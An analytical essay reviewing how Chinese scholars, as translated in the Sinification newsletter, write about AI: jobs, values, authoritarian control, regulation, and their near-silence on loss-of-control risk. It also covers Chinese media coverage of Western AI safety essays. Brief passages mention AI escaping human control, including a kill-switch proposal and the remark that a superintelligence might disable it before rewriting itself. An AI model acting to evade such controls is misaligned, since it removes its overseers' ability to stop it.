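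Di's example of the entrepreneur fits the argument poorly, because the entrepreneur makes money by taking the Chinese elements out. The remaining story, in which a rich man falls for an ordinary woman, was already familiar to Western audiences. Farquharson also doubts that such videos convey Chinese values. Di's other example is TikTok, which Di credits with helping Trump against a media establishment that favoured the Democrats. If so, a Chinese-owned platform strengthened one American ideology against another without promoting China's.

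In a September 2025 interview that Sinification reprinted, Zheng Yongnian raises a more basic difficulty, though he was not responding to Di. Zheng says DeepSeek produces knowledge the same way ChatGPT does, by taking in text and distilling it. The best scientific papers are in English, including those by Chinese scientists, and Chinese social scientists mostly apply Western theories to Chinese facts. A model trained on this material will explain China in Western terms, whichever country built it. Zheng calls this colonisation and thinks the remedy is to change what goes into the models. Chinese scholars would first have to turn the country's own experience into theories worth learning from.

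Zheng admits this is far off. Many universities claim to have built an independent system of knowledge already, but some of their economics books just replace "Western" with "Chinese" in the title. Zheng's model is the anthropologist Fei Xiaotong, who used Western methods to study Chinese village life in the Republican era. Li Bozhong, a historian at Peking University, doubts that China can do without Western theories at all. In the October 2025 digest, Li compares the attempt to traditional Chinese medicine, which could not function without Western diagnostic technology.

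Zheng's argument is conceptually plausible, but Zheng gives no figures on DeepSeek's training data and does not compare its answers with ChatGPT's. Zheng also leaves out that after a model has learned from text, developers train it further to prefer some answers and refuse others, and that in China they must also satisfy the censors. A Chinese chatbot may therefore use American economics to explain inflation and still follow Beijing's line on Taiwan. Di is right that a developer can influence its users' opinions, as is Zheng that nationality alone does not decide what a model teaches.

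ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) supports one part of Di's case, since censorship has not stopped Chinese models from competing abroad. But people may choose a model for its price or coding ability and never ask it about politics. Open-weight release also weakens China's control over the values its models express, because foreign developers can retrain them to give different answers. Zheng also expects open-source development to make Chinese and American AI more alike, which would leave little that is distinctly Chinese to spread.

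### People who stop thinking

Zheng also worries about how AI will affect its users, whatever values it carries. The first three industrial revolutions freed people from physical labour, and AI is now freeing them from intellectual labour. Zheng fears that many will lose the ability to think, and calls this "artificial ignorance", a harm people do to themselves. In an article summarised in the September 2025 digest, Zheng writes of "empty-shell people" who have withdrawn from ambition, buy Labubu dolls for comfort and join mobs online. Once work no longer defines people, Zheng says, they become the product. As a remedy, Zheng proposes a humanist education and what the philosopher Hannah Arendt called "action", or taking part in public life with others.

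Xu Jilin, the Shanghai historian, is more pessimistic. Xu calls AI the third great revolution, after agriculture and industry. In Xu's view, farming bound people to land, industry bound them to machines, and AI is binding them to systems. Xu would like to see a revival of the humanism of the Axial Age, the period around the middle of the first millennium BC when Confucius, the Buddha and the Greek philosophers taught. Xu thinks this is unlikely because rivalry between the great powers pushes each to keep developing AI without restraint.

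One of the two fears is easier to address than the other. A student who lets a chatbot write every essay could stop, and a school could set exams without one, but a person who needs an AI system to get a job, a loan or a hospital appointment cannot opt out alone. Xu's comparison with land and machines is therefore the more serious warning, although people eventually limited their dependence on both through land reform and labour law. Neither summary includes evidence that AI has already changed how people think.

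### AI as an instrument of rule

Tao Dongfeng, a professor of Chinese literature known for liberal essays, sees AI as both a path to totalitarian rule and a tool of it. The "biopolitics" in the title of Tao's essay, *Beware the Authoritarian Biopolitics of the AI Age*, refers to power over people's bodies and biological lives. Tao imagines a ruler who no longer needs propaganda or violence to secure absolute loyalty, because "simply implanting a tiny, completely invisible chip is sufficient". If such a chip were possible, it would also end Di's "distribution according to disruption", because people with absolute loyalty would not cause disruption.

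Kristin Shi-Kupfer, a China scholar at Trier University who wrote the guest introduction, asks how such an essay could appear in China and stay online. Shi-Kupfer suggests that the authorities may have wanted to see how people would react, and also calls Tao a master of the "edge ball" [擦边球], a table-tennis term for a shot that clips the edge of the table and counts. Tao draws mostly on foreign examples, including Nazi Germany and works of fiction, so a censor would have to draw the parallel with China before objecting to it.

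The chip is science fiction for now, but AI already helps Chinese censors. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a system that spans government and private companies and now relies on powerful AI. It restricts what people can read and say, which is a cruder form of control than the one Tao fears.

Di supports some of the things Tao fears. In the April speech, Di proposes requiring real names for every purchase and transaction, so that software can identify officials who are probably corrupt. Di also wants civil servants at every level to use AI models to interpret the top leaders' documents directly. Orders would then reach the grassroots quickly, and the old struggle between emperor, ministers and bureaucracy might end.

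This assumes that local officials fail to carry out orders because they misunderstand or resist them. Two other authors whom Sinification has summarised give different reasons. Lü Dewen, a sociologist at Wuhan University, writes in the October 2025 digest that local governments have run out of money and satellite supervision has suppressed local initiative. In the June 2026 digest, a pseudonymous researcher who did fieldwork in a poor county reports that officials cannot meet their superiors' deadlines for showcase projects without breaking the rules. The researcher adds that numerical anti-corruption rankings punish small counties for having too few cases. Faster orders and more data would make both problems worse.

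Di's model would still need a middleman to interpret leaders' documents, which are often vague. Whoever trains the model would decide what those documents mean for a village road or a school budget, a power that ministers and provincial governors now share.

### How much to regulate

Xue Zhaofeng, an economist who teaches part-time at Peking University, thinks regulators should accept that they cannot govern everything about AI. In the October 2025 digest, Xue describes three trends as largely irreversible. People want less toil, they give up their privacy, and data analysis distinguishes ever more finely between individuals. Xue thinks regulators should weigh the drawbacks of each further intervention against its benefits, and tighten or loosen regulation as conditions change.

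That is a sensible test for harms that a government can measure and later repair, such as a misleading advertisement, but it works less well where a mistake is hard to undo. Xue's second trend is also partly a result of policy, because people cannot choose privacy if the state requires real names for every purchase, as Di proposes.

Zheng wants lighter rules for a different reason. In the September 2025 interview, Zheng says that the United States has no federal framework for AI, that the European Union has stifled innovation, and that China sits between them. Zheng thinks China regulates too much, and cites Manus, an AI start-up from Wuhan that moved to Singapore. Zheng would keep China's protections for workers and the environment but make it easier to put new technology to use. In the May 2026 digest, Zheng warns more bluntly against businesses being "governed to death". Xu, by contrast,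 calls Europe's caution prudent.

A single company's departure is weak evidence, since start-ups also move to reach foreign investors and customers, and Zheng does not show that regulation drove Manus out. Beijing seems to have drawn the opposite conclusion to Zheng's. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), an automated news digest, reported in May 2026 that China's planning agency had blocked a foreign takeover of Manus. It also listed penalties for three apps that broke the rules on labelling AI-generated content.

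Other authors treat regulation as part of the contest with the West. In the May 2026 digest, Wang Wen and Ding Zhuang, of a think tank at Renmin University, argue that Western "ethics first" standards for AI hold back latecomers, while security exemptions leave Western countries free to do as they like. Huang Ping wants China to use its new official AI dialogue with Washington to help write the rules before others settle them. Huang worries that Chinese AI will otherwise be confined to its home market.

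### Loss of control

None of the newsletter issues examined focuses on loss-of-control risk, the danger that AI systems act against human intentions and cannot be stopped. The issues examined include the AI sections of four monthly digests from 2025 and 2026. In the June 2026 digest, Tsinghua scholar Sun Chenghao mentions AI safety, but only as a low-sensitivity subject, like food security, on which China and Europe could cooperate.

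Di dismisses superintelligence as an American dream and so has little reason to discuss its danger. Cai takes human-level AI seriously but is concerned with its effect on employment. In the *Study Times* article, Cai borrows the term "alignment", which AI researchers use for making systems act as people intend, and applies it to making AI development serve job creation.

Shi-Kupfer's introduction to Tao comes closest to discussing AI as a threat to humanity. Shi-Kupfer mentions that some Chinese entrepreneurs signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training advanced AI, and that users of the question-and-answer site Zhihu discuss AI turning against humans, which some of them present as salvation from a corrupt society. Cowhig also found a report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times in September 2026 on three Anthropic researchers who warned that AI could destroy humanity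 within the decade.

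## How far the translations show what China's elite thinks

Sinification does not discuss loss of control over AI. This could mean that China's elite does not worry about it, or only that such worries never reached the newsletter. An outlet, the censors and Sinification's editors can each block or change a Chinese author's opinion before it reaches English readers.

### From the author to the English reader

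Authors first decide what they can safely write. Readers cannot see what the authors leave out, but some of what is published is blunt. In Sinification's August 2026 digest, Yang Zaiping, the founding head of an Asian financial association, calls "ultra-leftist" thinking the main obstacle to China's economy. The dangers of AI are a safer subject, since Xi Jinping has warned of them himself. So fear of punishment is a poor explanation for why the translated authors neglect the risk of losing control of AI.

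Only some of their work goes through an editor. Cai Fang's proposals on jobs appeared in *Beijing Daily*, an official newspaper, whereas Hou Hong, a management scholar at Peking University, posted an essay on open-source AI to an account under Hou's own name. Sinification names the outlet for each entry, but usually in Chinese characters and without explanation, so most readers cannot tell a Party newspaper from a personal blog.

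An essay can also disappear after publication. When the former premier Zhu Rongji died in August 2026, the economist Zhao Jian wrote an obituary that mourned a time when people said what they thought. It vanished a day later from WeChat, China's main messaging and publishing app, but remained available in Sinification's translation. Tao Dongfeng's essay on AI and authoritarian rule stayed online. The editors can translate an essay that they find in time, but they may never hear of one that disappears sooner.

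The editors then choose from what remains, and they favour surprising pieces. In the July and August overviews, Jacob Mardell calls one author's conclusion "refreshing" and another's account "unusually frank". According to Sinocism, the AI commentary they skipped as boilerplate in July 2026 included pieces on a new international AI organisation that Xi had announced and on a Chinese model said to rival American ones. Their selection therefore shows the range of establishment opinion, but not which opinions are common.

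Summaries leave out more of an essay's argument. The one-line entry for Hou's essay in the August digest mentions only that American support for open-source AI is growing. In the full paragraph, Hou doubts that Chinese companies can make money from open models, and reports that Kimi changed the terms of its K3 model so that foreign cloud platforms must sign a separate agreement. Someone who read only the one-line entries would miss this evidence against Di Dongsheng's plan to win foreign markets with free models.

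### Fifteen entries about AI

Five of the monthly digests contain 144 entries, and the editors filed 15 of them under headings for AI, chips or technology.

| Digest | All entries | AI entries | Subjects of the AI entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 29 | 4 | Dependence on systems, births, social media, jobs |
| October 2025, part 1 | 20 | 3 | Chip instruction sets, state support, limits of regulation |
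| May 2026 | 36 | 3 | Falling prices, consumer apps, military power |
| July 2026 | 30 | 2 | American concepts, cheap models |
| August 2026 | 29 | 3 | Selling AI services abroad, open-source profits, electricity |

None of the fifteen is about loss-of-control risk. Authors in other parts of the digests sometimes mention AI. In August 2026, for example, the foreign-policy scholar Wang Fan worried that AI could end the nuclear stalemate and make it possible for wars to have clear winners again.

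Fifteen entries are too few to prove much. If one in ten Chinese commentaries on AI dealt with loss of control, a random sample of fifteen would still contain none about one time in five. A random sample of seven, the number from the two 2025 digests, would contain none nearly half the time. The editors do not choose entries at random, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The authors' professions also affect which topics appear. Only three of the fifteen entries come from people with technical posts: Tang Zhimin on chips, Liu Shaoshan on electricity, and Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Most of the others are by social scientists, who tend to write about jobs, markets and state power. Even Zhu writes mainly about culture. He wants China to stop copying the American story of an "AGI race" and to build AGI around values, drawing on Chinese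 thought about the "heart", instead of trusting in data. In the summary, this is a way to stop following America, though it could also be the start of an argument about safety.

### Access and influence

Sinification's biography of Di lists exchanges with officials at several ministries. Its May 2026 digest notes that Di and Ji Xianbai published an article that month on America's "techno-industrial complex" in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. This shows that Di has access, but officials may listen to a professor without taking the advice, and a Party journal may print an article because it supports a policy that leaders have already chosen. Evidence of influence would be a decision that moved towards something Di had already proposed.

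*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a case in which scholars' published proposals may have influenced policy. In April 2023, China's internet regulator drafted rules that would have made AI developers ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and output, which was effectively impossible. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments, and the final rules in July reflected many of them. But Baidu and other companies were quietly lobbying for similar changes, so the scholars were not solely responsible. Sinification offers no comparable evidence of policy before and after Di's proposals.

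### Where official policy agrees and differs

The government has done more about AI safety than the translated essays suggest. In August 2024, Sheehan reported in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing, although geopolitical competition still shaped the subject. The month before, the Third Plenum, a meeting of senior Party officials, had called for a system to supervise AI safety. Singer and Sheehan recount that in early 2025 sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments much like those that companies from around the world had made in Seoul. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which calls itself China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, launched a few weeks later. In April, Xi warned at a Politburo study session on AI that the technology could bring unprecedented risks and challenges.

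China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in July 2025, called for risk assessment and safety testing alongside wider access to AI. A year later, China launched the new organisation that Sinification's editors had passed over. Human Rights in China (2026), an advocacy group, describes it as a 29-country body based in Shanghai, and notes that Xi attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that year, his first in-person attendance since 2018.

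These documents do not establish that China's leaders fear losing control of AI. "Unprecedented risks" is a broad phrase, and until about 2023 "AI safety" in China mostly meant controlling content. Singer and Sheehan found that a growing number of senior academics close to the government had begun to talk about catastrophic risks, including loss of human control. Progress beyond those experts was slow. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical specialists to discuss safety. The Chinese delegation, more focused on foreign affairs, had other priorities, and the talks stalled.

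The essays are much closer to official thinking on jobs. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan finds that fear of AI-driven unemployment has risen sharply over two years among the public, policy specialists and, as far as outsiders can tell, senior officials. The Party is now also worried about the public's anxiety itself. Cai Fang's essays fit this trend well, but Cai may be responding to the same conditions as the officials rather than persuading them.

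Di's description of Chinese AI companies as living on customer revenue fits the evidence less well. Singer and Sheehan report that venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the year to early 2025. State-owned companies and local governments, many of them deep in debt, led in adopting DeepSeek's models, partly to show Beijing that they were following its priorities.

China's policy on talent conflicts with Liu Shaoshan's advice to help Chinese experts work abroad. By mid-2025 some DeepSeek employees had reportedly given up their passports, and the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Liu meant work in poorer countries, but a government worried about researchers carrying secrets abroad is unlikely to prioritise sending them there.

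Zheng Yongnian's request for lighter regulation is part of a long-running argument inside the system. Singer and Sheehan think Beijing loosens its rules when it feels behind in technology and tightens them when it feels strong. In 2025 Chinese AI looked strong but the economy looked weak, so the usual pattern gave no clear indication of which way regulation would go. The internet regulator registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before, while its teams checked how models answered politically sensitive questions. The translated authors say little about this kind of control, although it affects every Chinese chatbot.

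In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down and asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) covers the commerce ministry's response. *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry described Amodei's warning about China as fearmongering. State media, however, accepted that AI is dangerous. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in the *Global Times*, cites an expert who said that no winner could escape the risks and that countries should cooperate.

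Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, was blunter at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. According to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), Gao said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should concentrate on making AI trustworthy. Gao runs a large laboratory, so the lack of AI researchers in Sinification cannot fully explain its lack of alarm. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports a similar position, though the "leaders" in its title are AI experts. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describe the wider mood in Chinese technology and policy circles as scepticism about a slowdown rather than rejection of it.

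### Chinese coverage of Western warnings

Chinese technology media discuss loss of control much more than the writers Sinification translates do. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) analyses 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. Two of the essays, Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" and the scenario "AI 2027", were each covered in more than twenty articles. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, estimates that this coverage probably reached over a million readers.

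Duff classed 85 per cent of the sources as neutral, meaning that the writer took no position on the essay. Only 43 per cent mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 per cent for "AI 2027" and 18 per cent for Amodei's essay. The financial news service Wall Street News translated almost all of Amodei's text but left out the paragraph in which he singled out the Communist Party as a threat.

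An earlier study, which Duff cites, examined nine Chinese items about "AI 2027", mostly from the first days after its release in April 2025. They included a news article, a discussion thread on Zhihu, two videos and several blogs. The news article, which appeared on two mainstream sites, included a timeline that left out every event involving China. Since the original English website was accessible in China, the researchers thought that writers had probably censored themselves. Zhihu users were franker, and some dismissed the scenario as near science fiction or complained that it was biased against China. One of the most faithful retellings was presented as science fiction and had 24 views.

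Duff sees "serious, sympathetic engagement" in the larger sample. The numbers support "serious" better than "sympathetic", because a writer who summarises an essay without comment may not agree with it. Duff collected only coverage of these four essays, so the study cannot show how much of China's writing about AI concerns loss of control. It does show that Chinese outlets can publish the argument and that many people interested in technology have read it.

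The professors translated in Sinification write freely about rivalry with America but hardly mention loss of control, while technology media explain loss of control but often cut material about the rivalry. A foreign essay that describes the Party as a danger is probably harder to print than a Chinese professor's plan for beating America.

### What other translators have found

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, translates Chinese writing about AI in a newsletter called ChinAI. An early issue, *The Bostrom of China?*, summarises a long essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, where Cai also works. The title compares Zhao with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Zhao treats self-driving cars, unemployment, the weakening of human relationships and AI weapons as near-term problems, and superintelligence as a threat to humanity's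 existence.

Zhao proposes two safety conditions. People should first have almost unlimited energy, for example from very efficient solar power, so that they would not have to compete with a superintelligence for resources. Engineers should also build in a kind of bomb that destroys any AI system that tries to change its own programming. Neither condition would be enough, because a superintelligence could want land, materials or freedom from interference even if energy were abundant, and a system clever enough to be dangerous might disable the bomb before rewriting itself.

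Zhao also wants a new kind of world politics, based on the old Chinese idea of *tianxia*, or "all under heaven". Such an order might remove the great-power rivalry that makes Xu Jilin so pessimistic about restraint, though the rivals would have to agree to it first. Zhao is only one philosopher, but the essay shows that a scholar at a leading state academy could publish on AI's existential risk years before Di called superintelligence an American dream.

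CSIS, a think tank in Washington, runs another translation project, Interpret: China, which includes both official texts and scholars' essays. Its AI list includes a vice-minister's speech, a white paper from a government research institute and an explanation of algorithm rules by the internet regulator. In one article, Tsinghua researchers argue that American and Chinese officials would make more progress on AI and crime than on military AI. Readers can compare a professor's proposal with what the state has published, which is difficult with Sinification alone.

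Translated essays retain any mistakes their writers made about America. In *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, Lu translated an editorial for ChinAI from the *Beijing Cultural Review*, a journal that Ding considers influential among Chinese liberal intellectuals. The editorial contrasts DeepSeek's "human-centered" approach with American technology capital, which it accuses of exaggerating the rivalry with China for profit. Ding finds some of these comparisons too crude and has argued that Chinese thinkers misperceive American technology strategy.

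The reaction to Amodei's essay contains a similar simplification. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) quoted Chinese experts who said that supporters and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China. Amodei's request for chip restrictions partly supports their claim, but they overlook a real disagreement about whether American companies should slow down at all. Other Chinese authors are more careful. Huang Ping, in the May 2026 digest, divides American politics into Trump, the tech right, hardliners concerned with manufacturing jobs, the pro-Israel camp and the Democrats, and advises Beijing to approach each differently on AI.
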